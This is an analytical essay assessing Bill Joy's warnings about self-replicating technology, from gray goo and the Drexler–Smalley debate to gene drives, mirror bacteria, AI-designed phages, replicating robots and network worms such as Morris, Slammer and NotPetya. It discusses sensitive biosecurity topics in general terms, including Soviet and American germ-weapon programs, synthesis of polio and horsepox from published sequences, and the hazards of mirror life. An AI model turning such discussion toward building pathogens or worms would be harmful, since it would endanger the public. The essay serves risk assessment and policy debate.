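Carbon dioxide is so thinly spread that it would limit the replicators' growth. Smaller replicators would copy themselves faster, but very small ones would not last long in ultraviolet light without a shield. Freitas settles on a radius of 275 nanometers, including a thick graphite coat, and a replication time of 2,750 seconds, or about 46 minutes.

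If the dust began with one replicator and travel time is ignored, it would block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it after 2.0 days. People who noticed the dimming at 1 percent would have about three and a half hours left. Growth would then slow sharply because shaded replicators cannot work, but the dust would have used only 0.2 percent of the carbon in the air by then. Freitas hoped that better dust monitors would detect it much earlier.

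In a second message two days later, Finney called this "an amazingly virulent threat." Freitas proposed clearing the air with non-replicating robots that would draw fine nets through the whole atmosphere in about a day. Finney replied that if the robots missed any of the dust, they would have to start again.

Finney took most comfort from doubts that anyone could make a replicator from those four elements alone. Most designs of any size needed other elements too. Freitas himself thought making one from only the four would be very difficult, and his best example was a component in which they made up 91 percent of the weight. The two-day figure also does not account for wind. Dust from a single release would take about a month to spread around the world, so a two-day blackout would require many releases far apart.

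### Whether anyone could build an assembler

All these calculations assume that assemblers are possible. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules, said they were not. The subtitle of his September 2001 *Scientific American* article, "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots," gives "never" as the answer to how soon Drexler's robots will arrive.

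Smalley had two main objections. The "fat fingers" problem is that an assembler's fingers would not all fit in the very small space where a chemical reaction takes place. The reaction involves many atoms, the assembler would need a separate finger to control each one, and the fingers are also made of atoms. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom may bond to the finger holding it, so the assembler cannot let go.

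Drexler replied in an open letter, which became the first of four between them in Chemical & Engineering News. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms already hold one another in place. He argued that building molecules cannot require control of each atom, because enzymes and ribosomes bring molecules together without it.

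Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but used it to raise a new objection. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so a machine that relied on them could not make anything that water would spoil. Living things produce wood and bone but not steel, copper or silicon crystals. A water-based replicator would also share many of the weaknesses of living things. If Drexler meant a dry machine that could do what enzymes do, he was assuming a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries."

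Drexler answered that he did mean dry machines. In a molecular factory, conveyors and arms would bring molecules together, and careful positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that you cannot make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together, and that two molecules pushed together will usually react in some way you did not want. He thought an arm could reliably perform very few reactions.

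Neither man settled the matter. Drexler was right that Smalley had first attacked a machine nobody had proposed, and chemists already knew that some enzymes work in solvents containing hardly any water. According to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote in June 2004 that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim that controlled chemistry needs water. But the weakness of Smalley's argument doesn't show that assemblers would work. Experiments would have to show how many reactions an arm can perform reliably, and Drexler had only calculations. Before the debate began, physicists had used the tips of scanning microscopes to move single atoms and to make and break single bonds, but one at a time and with equipment that fills a table.

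Freitas and Merkle point out that Smalley's two original objections apply to building things by mechanical positioning, not to self-replication. Cells replicate without mechanical arms. If Smalley was right, people could still build artificial replicators, but these would be wet and soft, made of much the same materials as bacteria, with no diamond shell and no obvious advantage over the microbes that already compete for the same food. His argument would therefore remove much of the reason to fear gray goo more than a new germ.

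Baum reports that Smalley thought talk of nanotechnology's dangers threatened support for the field, and lists Joy's essay among the works that had spread the idea that it was dangerous. Drexler accused Smalley of trying to calm people with false claims of impossibility. He argued that the United States and its allies had to pursue the research vigorously because others might abuse it.

### Factories instead of free-living replicators

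By then Drexler had moved away from the replicator in the bottle. In his letters to Smalley he described desktop factories with "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots." He and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, made the full case in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004).

Phoenix and Drexler argued that useful molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. A factory can hold vast numbers of tiny arms, each fixed in place and doing one job, which solves the problem of making a gram of diamond without releasing anything. Such a system does not need to be able to move about, live on natural resources or change by small mutations. A small machine that did all its own foraging and building would be harder to design and less efficient at making things.

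These factories could still self-replicate by the plain definition, since Drexler told Smalley that they could build more factories. But they would depend on people for prepared chemicals, power and instructions, so they would have very low closure. In a field or an ocean, their reproduction number would be zero. The paper shows that people could have most of the benefits of molecular machines without building any that copy themselves outdoors, but it does not show that molecular machines cannot copy themselves.

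Phoenix and Drexler thought that people could build gray goo, though "with great difficulty and little incentive," and that the law should prohibit it. They worried more about ordinary weapons made in molecular factories, which would be easier to build and more attractive to governments.

In July 2004, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering concluded on less technical grounds that self-replicating machines lay too far in the future to concern regulators. Their joint report gave more attention to the possible health effects of loose nanoparticles already in production. Their judgment about timing has so far held up better than Joy's, because the twenty years he allowed for assemblers have passed without anyone building one.

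### The accident and the deliberate design

Joy told the interviewer Casey Walker that a disaster could follow from good or bad intent, and could start as an accident or even from "a couple of benign things."

For molecular machines, the simple laboratory accident is now the weakest part of his case. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes a list from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology of five abilities that gray goo would have to combine in one tiny package:

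- It must be able to travel through the environment.
- It needs a thin shell that keeps out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light.
- It must carry a full set of plans and a computer to read them.
- It must break down whatever it finds into simple ingredients.
- It must turn those ingredients into working parts.

A factory's arms would have only the last of these abilities, and an arm that fell out of its factory would stop working. An engineer would have to add the other four on purpose. Without them, an assembler spilled from a laboratory would stop working rather than multiply.

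The center's conclusion that molecular manufacturing poses "absolutely no risk" of creating gray goo by accident is too strong. In his 2000 paper, Freitas thought an accident highly unlikely but allowed that one could result from experiments meant to create artificial life, perhaps by letting designs evolve. Replicators built for a useful purpose could also cause accidents. Joy lists environmental cleanup among the promised benefits of assemblers, and a machine that digested spilled oil, copied itself and drifted to the next spill would already have most of the five abilities.

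Freitas thought that the greatest near-term risk might come from simple replicators that live on one uniform, energy-rich material. His main example is tire rubber and the tar in roads, because vehicles would carry the replicators from one supply to the next. The damage would be ruinously expensive, but it would not end life on Earth. Engineers could avoid the risk by making cleanup machines in a factory and giving them no means of copying themselves.

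In principle, someone could still build gray goo deliberately. The limits Freitas calculated do not rule out a replicator that lives on plants and animals, and Phoenix and Drexler accepted that physics allows one. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw almost no military or commercial use for gray goo and only limited value to terrorists, but thought someone might use it for blackmail. It also feared that irresponsible hobbyists, like those who release computer viruses, might build it.

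That comparison recalls Joy's concern about knowledge-enabled mass destruction (KMD). People who release computer viruses often cannot write them and instead download someone else's work. Designing the first free-living molecular replicator would probably take a large, skilled team rather than the lone attacker Joy feared. But if that team published its plans, and many people by then owned machines that could build from them, one person could make a replicator. Joy's argument about nanotechnology depends on both of those conditions, as well as on someone designing the replicator in the first place.

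### Molecular replicators today

Laboratories have molecular replicators, but they are much closer to the self-copying peptide than to Drexler's "bacteria." Some of the most successful are made of DNA. Chemists can fold a long DNA strand into a flat tile by adding short strands that hold the folds in place, a method called DNA origami. In 2017 Xiaojin He and colleagues reported in *Nature Materials* that small rafts of these tiles could serve as templates for more rafts. Loose tiles settle onto a finished raft, ultraviolet light links them together, and heat separates the new raft from the old. The number of rafts roughly doubled in each cycle and grew more than seven-million-fold in 24 cycles.

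This growth is exponential, but the rafts depend on researchers to supply ready-folded tiles and change the temperature and light at the right times. In 2023 Feng Zhou and colleagues, writing in *Science Robotics*, extended the approach to three-dimensional devices that position and join DNA parts, including the parts for copies of themselves. They too had to provide the parts and control the conditions.

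RNA enzymes come closer to making themselves from small pieces. They long had the same problem as the peptide, because a new strand sticks to the one it was copied from. In 2025 James Attwater and colleagues described a way around this in *Nature Chemistry*. They supplied building blocks three letters long, which bind to separated strands and keep them from pairing up again. An RNA enzyme could then copy short double strands exponentially, including a fragment of itself, through repeated changes of acidity and cycles of freezing and thawing.

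In 2026 Edoardo Gianni and colleagues reported in *Science* an RNA enzyme only 45 letters long, called QT45, that can make both its complementary strand, from which RNA is copied, and a new copy of itself. The two reactions take place separately, in slightly alkaline ice, and use three-letter blocks that carry their own chemical energy. Each reaction yielded about 0.2 percent after 72 days, a period in which Freitas's hypothetical replicator would copy itself some 60,000 times.

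QT45 is very important to origin-of-life researchers because such a small molecule might have arisen by chance. It ranks very low as a danger because it needs ingredients that chemists must prepare, and outside the laboratory it would meet RNA-degrading enzymes, which are found almost everywhere there is life.

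## Engineered organisms, which already replicate

Bacteria can replicate without anyone preparing their ingredients, and viruses get theirs from the cells they infect. Engineered organisms are therefore the only GNR products that certainly meet the first two premises of Joy's argument, that they can replicate and can do so outdoors. But organisms replicated long before anyone could engineer them, so replication alone cannot make engineered organisms a new kind of threat.

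Joy fears that genetic engineering gives people the power to create a "White Plague", "whether militarily, accidentally, or in a deliberate terrorist act." In Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, the disease kills women and spares men, who carry it from place to place.

Most engineered organisms could not spread on their own in the wild. Joy notes that American regulators had already approved about 50 engineered crops for unlimited release. Crops replicate, but mostly where farmers look after them. Michael Crawley and colleagues planted engineered and ordinary versions of four crops in twelve British habitats and followed them for ten years. They reported in *Nature* in 2001 that the engineered plants never outlasted the ordinary ones and that the plants in almost all the plots had died out. In the wild, these crops had a reproduction number (R) below 1. However, nobody had designed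 them to survive there, and a crop engineered to tolerate drought might do better.

### Biological weapons and the NBC label

Natural smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet germ-weapons program, wrote in his memoirs that the program stockpiled the virus by the ton. Joy classes such programs as nuclear, biological and chemical (NBC) technologies, but a stock of smallpox already had the amplifying power he attributes to genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR).

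Joy's contrast fits the American program better. His source on that program was a talk by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the government to give up germ weapons. Meselson (1999) recalled in *The Problem of Biological Weapons* that the main research center had some 250 buildings and 3,400 employees by the end of the Second World War. A plant in Indiana could have filled 500,000 anthrax bombs a month, but the war ended before it made any anthrax. In the 1950s, officials secretly released harmless aerosols 173 times in Minneapolis, St. Louis and Winnipeg to work out how many bombs they would need for Soviet cities.

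Anthrax bacteria multiply in the factory and in each victim but hardly ever pass from one person to another (R is close to zero). The harm therefore depends on the amount released, which is why military planners had to calculate how many bombs they needed. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk and killed nearly 70 people downwind, but the victims did not start an epidemic. Runaway replication is a drawback for an army because it makes a weapon harder to aim. Before giving up biological weapons in 1969, the United States had replaced anthrax with tularemia, which also does not spread between people and which Meselson describes as more predictable.

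So replication does separate a White Plague from many of the old biological weapons. But this is a difference between contagious and non-contagious germs, and it applies to natural germs as well as engineered ones.

Joy's favorite precedent has less to do with replication than it seems. He writes that the United States gave up biological weapons because, once created, they could "easily be duplicated" and reach rogue nations or terrorists. Meselson's argument was about others copying the technology. He said that the American program was pioneering methods that were hard to develop but fairly easy to copy, so that many states could threaten destruction on a scale otherwise open to only a few major powers. This reasoning would hold even if the weapons could not copy themselves, and it would apply equally to a cheap missile. It supports Joy's concern about knowledge-enabled mass destruction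 (KMD).

Joy added terrorists to this argument. Meselson agreed that biotechnology could put mass destruction in "a multitude of hands", but he thought the outcome depended less on "lone misanthropes, hate groups, cults or even rogue governments" than on the leading states. Weeks before Joy's essay appeared, Meselson told a scientific meeting that the media exaggerated the threat of germ warfare, as Castillo reported in *Chemical Warfare Fears Misplaced, Meselson Says*. One leading state, the Soviet Union, did not follow the American example. Its officials thought the renunciation was a hoax and continued their own weapons program.

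Genetic engineering lets designers give a germ a combination of traits that evolution has not produced, and cheaper tools may let more people do this. Access to the technology has widened more slowly than Joy expected. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, yet its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin are not known to have killed anyone. The cult turned to nerve gas, which does not replicate, and killed people with it.

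### What limits an epidemic

A germ that spreads from person to person uses up the people it can infect. Those who recover are usually immune, at least for a while, and those who die cannot catch it again. Either way, each new patient meets fewer people who can still catch it, until R falls below 1 and the epidemic shrinks. If people mix at random and nobody intervenes, the share z who eventually catch the disease satisfies

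z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

where R is the value at the start. (This is the equation for the survival of a line of replicators, with z as the chance that the line survives.) At R = 1.5 the epidemic reaches 58 percent of people, at R = 2 about 80 percent, and at R = 3 about 94 percent. Even at R = 10, some 360,000 people in a world of eight billion would never catch it. Real people do not mix at random, and many would hide, so more would escape.

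A single epidemic is thus unlikely to kill everyone, even if it kills everyone it infects. But the calculation assumes that the germ lives only in people and disappears when the epidemic ends. If it survives elsewhere, it can later infect people it missed.

Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2019 that a fungal disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species and the presumed extinction of 90 of them. The fungus can persist in species that tolerate it and keep infecting the last members of more vulnerable species. The men who carry Herbert's plague are a similar reservoir.

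### Whether a virus can be too efficient

Brown and Duguid's rule that a virus must not be "too efficient" at killing its hosts is a milder version of biologists' old belief that all parasites become harmless in time. In 1982 Roy Anderson and Robert May replaced that belief with the more exact idea that natural selection favors whatever level of harm leads to the most new infections, and that level may be high.

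Suppose each patient infects 0.3 people a day and would recover after an average of ten days. If nobody dies, R is 3. If the disease kills half its patients and so halves the average time they are infectious, R falls to 1.5, which is still enough for an epidemic. If it kills two thirds and cuts that time to a third, R is 1 and the disease can barely sustain itself. Brown and Duguid's rule seems to hold in this example, but a virus that multiplies faster in the body may also spread more easily. If each patient with the virus that kills two thirds infected 0.6 people a day, R would be 2. Death also reduces R very little if it comes after most transmission has taken place. Untreated HIV kills most of the people it infects, but only after years in which they can pass it on.

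The best-known test began in Australia in 1950, when the government released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99 percent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, the virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues found that somewhat milder strains had taken over, because rabbits that lived longer spread the virus for longer. These strains still typically killed between 70 and 95 percent of the rabbits they infected. Later the rabbits evolved resistance, and the virus became more virulent again.

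Brown and Duguid were therefore right that killing too fast can limit a virus's spread, but wrong to suggest that this makes it safe. By the time milder strains had spread, the rabbit population had reportedly fallen from about 600 million to 100 million. An engineered virus would start with whatever virulence its makers gave it, and natural selection could make it milder only as it spread.

The limit can also disappear when the hosts change. In 2015 Andrew Read and colleagues reported in *PLOS Biology* that the deadliest strains of Marek's disease, a viral infection of chickens, killed unvaccinated birds too quickly to spread much. The same strains spread well in birds whose vaccine prevented death but not infection. Brown and Duguid add that human hosts can organize against a virus, which is a stronger reason for hope. Health workers eradicated smallpox by vaccination and isolation, although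 it had never become mild by itself.

### Deadlier viruses and viruses made from data

In 2001 an Australian team led by Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw reported in the *Journal of Virology* that they had accidentally made mousepox deadlier. They had hoped to develop a contraceptive for mice, a serious pest in Australia. Their altered virus killed mice with natural resistance and many that had been vaccinated. Mousepox is related to smallpox but does not infect people.

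The mousepox result supports Joy's fear that someone might create a terrible disease without meaning to. But the original virus already replicated, and the alteration made it better at defeating immunity. The team measured deaths among mice they had infected, not spread from mouse to mouse, so they did not show that R had risen. In a reply in the same journal, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs argued that earlier research could have predicted the result. If so, the accident was avoidable, but people who wanted such a result might also have been able to predict it.

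The synthesis of viruses shows the link between knowledge and replication more directly. In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's group at Stony Brook announced that it had made infectious poliovirus using only the virus's published genetic sequence as a guide. Other researchers reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, and a Canadian group reported in 2018 that it had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox that was thought to be extinct. People could copy such sequences freely, as Joy said of ideas in general, and someone with the right skills could use one to make a virus that replicated.

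None of these viruses was new, but access to them has changed, because destroying the last sample no longer guarantees that a virus is gone. This matters because viruses replicate, so one successful sample can be enough to start an epidemic. A virus from a freezer may already have started one. In 1977 a strain of influenza absent for twenty years spread around the world. It was so similar to strains from about 1950 that many virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial.

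Sceptics reply that a genetic sequence is not enough to make a virus. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2012), Kathleen Vogel examined the polio work and found that it depended on practical skills that Wimmer's laboratory had built up over many years and that written instructions did not convey. Joy's phrase "knowledge alone" does not distinguish information from skill. The objection applies most to lone amateurs and less to trained virologists, and better equipment can replace some of the skill.

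### Gene drives

An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to nearly all of them, so it can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animals. Some gene drives occur naturally, and researchers have built others to try to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

In the simplest case, every carrier passes the drive to all its offspring and the animals mate at random. The share of gene copies without the drive, q, then becomes q² in the next generation. A drive that starts at 1 percent reaches more than 99 percent in nine generations. In 2018 Kyros Kyrou and colleagues reported in *Nature Biotechnology* that a drive had wiped out caged mosquito populations within 7 to 11 generations.

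A gene drive is designed to replicate and spread without further help, so a small release can have the same final effect as a large one. This is very close to what Joy feared, but it could also benefit people by reducing malaria, which kills hundreds of thousands of them a year. The danger is mainly ecological and political. A drive might remove a species on which others depend, or spread into a country that had not agreed to it.

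Gene drives also spread too slowly to fit Joy's argument. They need sexual reproduction, so they cannot spread in bacteria or viruses, and they spread only as fast as their hosts breed. Nine generations might take less than a year in mosquitoes but would take more than two centuries in humans. Sceptics mainly reply that drives often fail, because mutations arise that block the copying and natural selection then favors them. Kyrou's group avoided this in caged mosquitoes by choosing a gene that could hardly change without harming the insect. A wild population is far larger and more varied, so resistance has more chances to appear.

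### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. None exists, and existing life could not evolve into one because all these molecules would have to reverse at once.

In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that nobody should make a mirror bacterium. Some of the 38 scientists had hoped to make one, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. They thought nobody would be able to make one for at least ten years.

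The warning is that much of what kills ordinary bacteria would not kill mirror bacteria. Viruses that attack bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Immune systems also rely on molecular shape. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the pieces that the immune system inspects and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the body clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

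Mirror bacteria might also live outdoors. Some people escape an ordinary epidemic because the germ depends on its hosts, but a germ that can live without hosts can kill them and still survive. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would invade many ecosystems and infect a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could use them to protect all living things.

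Mirror bacteria are the strongest support for Joy's emphasis on self-replication. Chemists already make useful mirror molecules, and the resistance to decay that would make mirror bacteria dangerous is an advantage in a drug. In its 2026 brief *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high." Two of the scientists behind the warning made the same distinction in Think Global Health, writing that the molecules cannot replicate in the environment or evolve to become more dangerous. But replication only partly explains the danger, since ordinary bacteria also replicate and other organisms keep them in check.

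Some researchers doubt that mirror bacteria would do well in the wild. In *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, a 2026 preprint, Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues modeled how mirror bacteria would compete with natural microbes for food. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, and established species would take most of the rest. Pla-Mauri and colleagues concluded that mirror bacteria were "highly unlikely" to establish themselves widely, and Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reported that natural cells would outcompete mirror ones.

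The sceptics emphasize that mirror bacteria should copy themselves slowly, which would lower R, while Adamala's group emphasizes that they should rarely die, which would raise it. Suppose natural bacteria in a pond copy themselves as often as they die, so that R is 1. A mirror version that copied itself a third as often but died a tenth as often would have an R of about 3.3. If it copied itself only a twentieth as often, with the same death rate, R would be 0.5. Nobody can measure these rates in an organism that doesn't exist, and they would vary from place to place. The sceptics' case should be strongest where food is scarce and weakest where predators and viruses cause most deaths among natural bacteria.

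Competition outdoors is also a poor guide to infection. Adamala and colleagues think that animals and plants contain enough nutrients without a left- or right-handed form for mirror bacteria to grow inside them. According to a presentation to the National Academies, which advise the United States government on science, the proposed hazards mostly depend on two assumptions: that mirror life would have few predators and that immune systems would not recognize it. Pla-Mauri and colleagues' results on competition have no bearing on the second.

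The warning had unusually quick effects. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The two scientists in Think Global Health knew of nobody who still aimed to create it. The National Academies (2026) published the proceedings of a workshop on mirror biology, and WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warned that work on beneficial enzymes could also help someone make mirror pathogens. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a global moratorium, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

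In July 2026 the United States banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms and for work that brings back extinct agents, if it could seriously harm society (United States Government, 2026). Privately funded laboratories can still do such work, and no binding international ban exists. The technical barriers are also falling. The Straits Times reports that in 2026 researchers in Minnesota used nonliving chemicals to assemble a cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, and the newspaper does not count it as alive. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life, which could give earlier warning but would not stop the bacteria from spreading.

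Engineers could make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories. An article in Think Global Health suggests this might make them safe but not secure, because someone with moderate training could remove the safeguard. A safeguard that prevents nearly every accidental release may therefore do nothing to stop a person who wants the bacteria to spread. Accidents and malice need different answers, which Joy tends not to distinguish.

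### Viruses designed by AI

In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers built and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these overcame bacterial resistance to the natural virus on which the designs were based. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot cure.

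The 16 viruses replicate, as natural viruses do, but their design was new. AI models had produced whole genomes that differed from any known in nature and still worked. Joy expected powerful computers to be combined with new knowledge of genetics, and these viruses are a clear example. They cannot infect people. Sceptics note that the natural virus is among the simplest known, with only 11 genes, and that about 19 in 20 designs failed. Scientists still had to build each virus and test it on living bacteria.

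AI has been less useful for mirror life so far. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that current models predict mirror components poorly because there is little data to train them on. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that a sufficiently powerful model could still bring the creation of mirror bacteria considerably closer.

A genome on a computer cannot infect anything, and the American policy of July 2026 generally allows scientists to design new organisms on a computer, even dangerous ones. Its restrictions on dangerous research apply once scientists propose to make the organisms.

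## Robots and software that copy themselves

Robot builders, unlike engineers who want a new organism, can't start with something that already replicates. Joy expected intelligence to make up for this, and thought it would be "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to one that makes evolved copies of itself.

### The small step

Joy may have reasoned that since people build robots, a robot as capable as a person could build one too. But people rely on thousands of companies for the materials, parts and power, and a robot that copied itself without help would have to do the work of all those companies.

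Intelligence would help most with design. A robot that understood engineering could plan its successor and copy its own software in minutes. To build the successor, it would still need iron or aluminum for the frame, copper for the motors, rare-earth metals for the magnets, lithium for the battery and very pure silicon for the chips. These come from mines on several continents, and each needs its own kind of refinery.

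Chips are the hardest part of a robot to make. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, and a chip may spend three months in a factory that cost over ten billion dollars. A robot could use older chips, which are easier to make, but it would have less computing power. Joy relied on robots' intelligence to make copying easy, but the advanced chips that support this intelligence also make the robots harder to copy.

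Assembly is the part of self-replication that engineers have come closest to automating. Since 2001 Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, has used robots to assemble other robots, in a factory that can run for up to a month without people. But the robots assemble parts brought in from elsewhere.

A robot also needs power and repairs. Making solar panels would require another factory, and spare parts would have to come from the same industries as the original ones. Without repairs, most robots might break down before finishing a copy, which would keep their reproduction number (R) below 1.

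The replicator would therefore be a whole industry, with robots as only one part. In the NASA study of a lunar factory, Freitas and Gilbreath aimed for a 100-ton factory that could copy itself in a year. Even if such factories never ran short of anything, people would have time to notice them, because they would need 24 years to grow from 100 tons to 1.7 billion tons, a little less than the weight of steel the world makes each year.

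The step to self-replication would be much smaller if intelligent robots already did most of the work in mines, refineries and chip factories. Those industries could then make more robots without human labor. But this would come at the end of a long economic change like the one Moravec described, and one robot couldn't do it after escaping from a laboratory.

### Robots that have copied themselves

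*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes simple robots that build copies of themselves out of cubes. *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005) explains how they work. Each cube is about four inches on a side and can swivel along a diagonal, and electromagnets hold the cubes together. A stack of four bends over and sets its top cube on the table. It then picks up more cubes from "feeding stations" and adds them to the new stack. A robot cannot reach over another of the same height, so the new one bends to help finish itself. The process takes about two and a half minutes.

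Each cube arrives with a motor, magnets and the complete replication program, so the robot does not copy its own instructions. The table supplies the power. The robot's closure is close to zero because it performs only the last few steps of assembly. Hod Lipson, who ran the laboratory, and a colleague observed that rabbits are good replicators in a forest, poor ones in a desert and abysmal ones in deep space.

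Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the RepRap project in 2005 to develop a 3D printer that could print parts for other printers like itself. By 2008, one printer had made the plastic parts for a second. Those made up about half of the machine's parts, not counting nuts and bolts. People still had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods, and assemble the machine.

Bowyer intended people to do this. He compared the printers to flowers, which reward insects with nectar for helping them reproduce. Hobbyists built thousands of RepRaps, altered the design and shared their improvements, which later printers inherited. This is the closest any machine has come to Joy's "evolved copies," but people made the changes, chose among them and built each new printer. Companies that sold similar printers often molded the plastic parts instead of printing them, because molding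 is faster.

In 2021, Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that they had made "xenobots" from living frog embryo cells, which formed clusters of about 3,000 cells covered in tiny beating hairs. In a dish of loose frog cells, the clusters swam about and pushed the loose cells into piles. The larger piles grew into new clusters that could swim and do the same.

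Ordinary round clusters produced two generations at most. A computer search for better shapes found a C, like Pac-Man, which raised the limit to four. The researchers had to provide fresh cells for each generation, and every line still died out. Outside the dish, R would be zero because ponds do not contain loose frog stem cells.

### Doubts about machine intelligence

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, replied to Joy in *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000). Just because chips get faster, he wrote, "doesn't mean they'll get smarter, let alone lead to self-replication." He saw no technology on the research horizon that would make computers intelligent. He also doubted that anyone could foresee where research would lead. The people who built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, for example, had wanted to save money on computers. Dertouzos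 proposed waiting to find out whether the dangers had a basis beyond imagination.

Kurzweil objected, and the magazine printed their exchange as *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. Kurzweil pointed out that Dertouzos had treated self-replication as harder than intelligence, although software viruses copy themselves without being very intelligent. He also cited a program that translated his spoken English into German as evidence that machines were getting smarter. Dertouzos answered that such programs imitated "a tiny corner of human behavior" and that nobody knew whether machine intelligence would be achieved, but he did not address the point about viruses.

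Brown and Duguid wrote that talking machines avoided the full complexity of human language, that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's learning, language, common sense or social skills. They had "even graver doubts" about the supposedly small step to a robot species. Experts at a robotics conference at MIT in 2000 had collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five.

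The doubts about AI's ability to use language and learn are now out of date. Models converse on almost any subject and pick up new tasks from a few examples. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), an AI model wrote the code and ran every experiment, while a researcher gave it instructions and checked the results. Dertouzos was right that faster chips would not be enough, since researchers also needed new training methods and enormous amounts of text. But those methods would have been of little use without the faster chips.

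The doubts about physical replication still stand. No robot can make its own chips or motors, and no factory can copy itself without people and suppliers. Lipson's cubes and the xenobots need controlled surroundings to replicate, as Brown and Duguid expected.

Dertouzos's advice to wait for evidence is reasonable for robots that would need years to double their numbers, but it would be poor advice for software, which can do so in seconds.

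### Worms and their damage

Joy wrote that replication on a network "at worst" disables a machine or takes down a network or one of its services. He had good reason to know, because the worm that Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released on 2 November 1988 infected machines running versions of Berkeley Unix, which Joy had developed. Some were Sun workstations. The worm reached perhaps 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the Internet.

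The Morris worm did not destroy files, and all the harm it did came from replication. Morris had programmed it to check whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven the new copy stayed anyway, in case the computer was falsely reporting one. That rate was far too high, and copies piled up until the computers could do little but run them. One person had caused the harm by misjudging a number, much as Joy feared might happen with other technologies. Estimates of the cost ranged from $100,000 to $10 million.

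The Slammer worm of January 2003 showed how fast software can spread. In its first minute, the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, too fast for any person to respond, it had infected about 90 percent of vulnerable computers, at least 75,000 machines. Growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies were clogging the network they spread through, and it stopped when few vulnerable computers were left.

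In May 2017 the WannaCry worm locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Hospitals canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The government later estimated that the attack cost the health service £92 million. A study of hospital records found no significant rise in deaths.

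NotPetya followed in June 2017 and cost much more. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as the Russian military, hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world and made their data unrecoverable. The shipping company Maersk could not process cargo normally at many of its ports and had to reinstall 45,000 computers. The drug company Merck lost so much production that it borrowed doses of a vaccine from an American government stockpile. Workers at Chernobyl had to measure radiation by hand. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

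These worms did no worse damage to computers than Joy had described, but he was wrong to contrast that damage with "substantial damage in the physical world." Hospitals, ports and factories had come to depend on their computers, so a worm that disabled the computers also stopped work there.

The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged machinery directly. It altered the speed of centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium, and analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 of them. It spread to many thousands of computers elsewhere but did not interfere with the equipment they controlled, because its makers had programmed it to act only on a particular arrangement of machines. This supports Joy's claim that an attacker could make a replicator selective. But selectivity can fail, as it did when the NotPetya attack on Ukraine also damaged companies in Russia.

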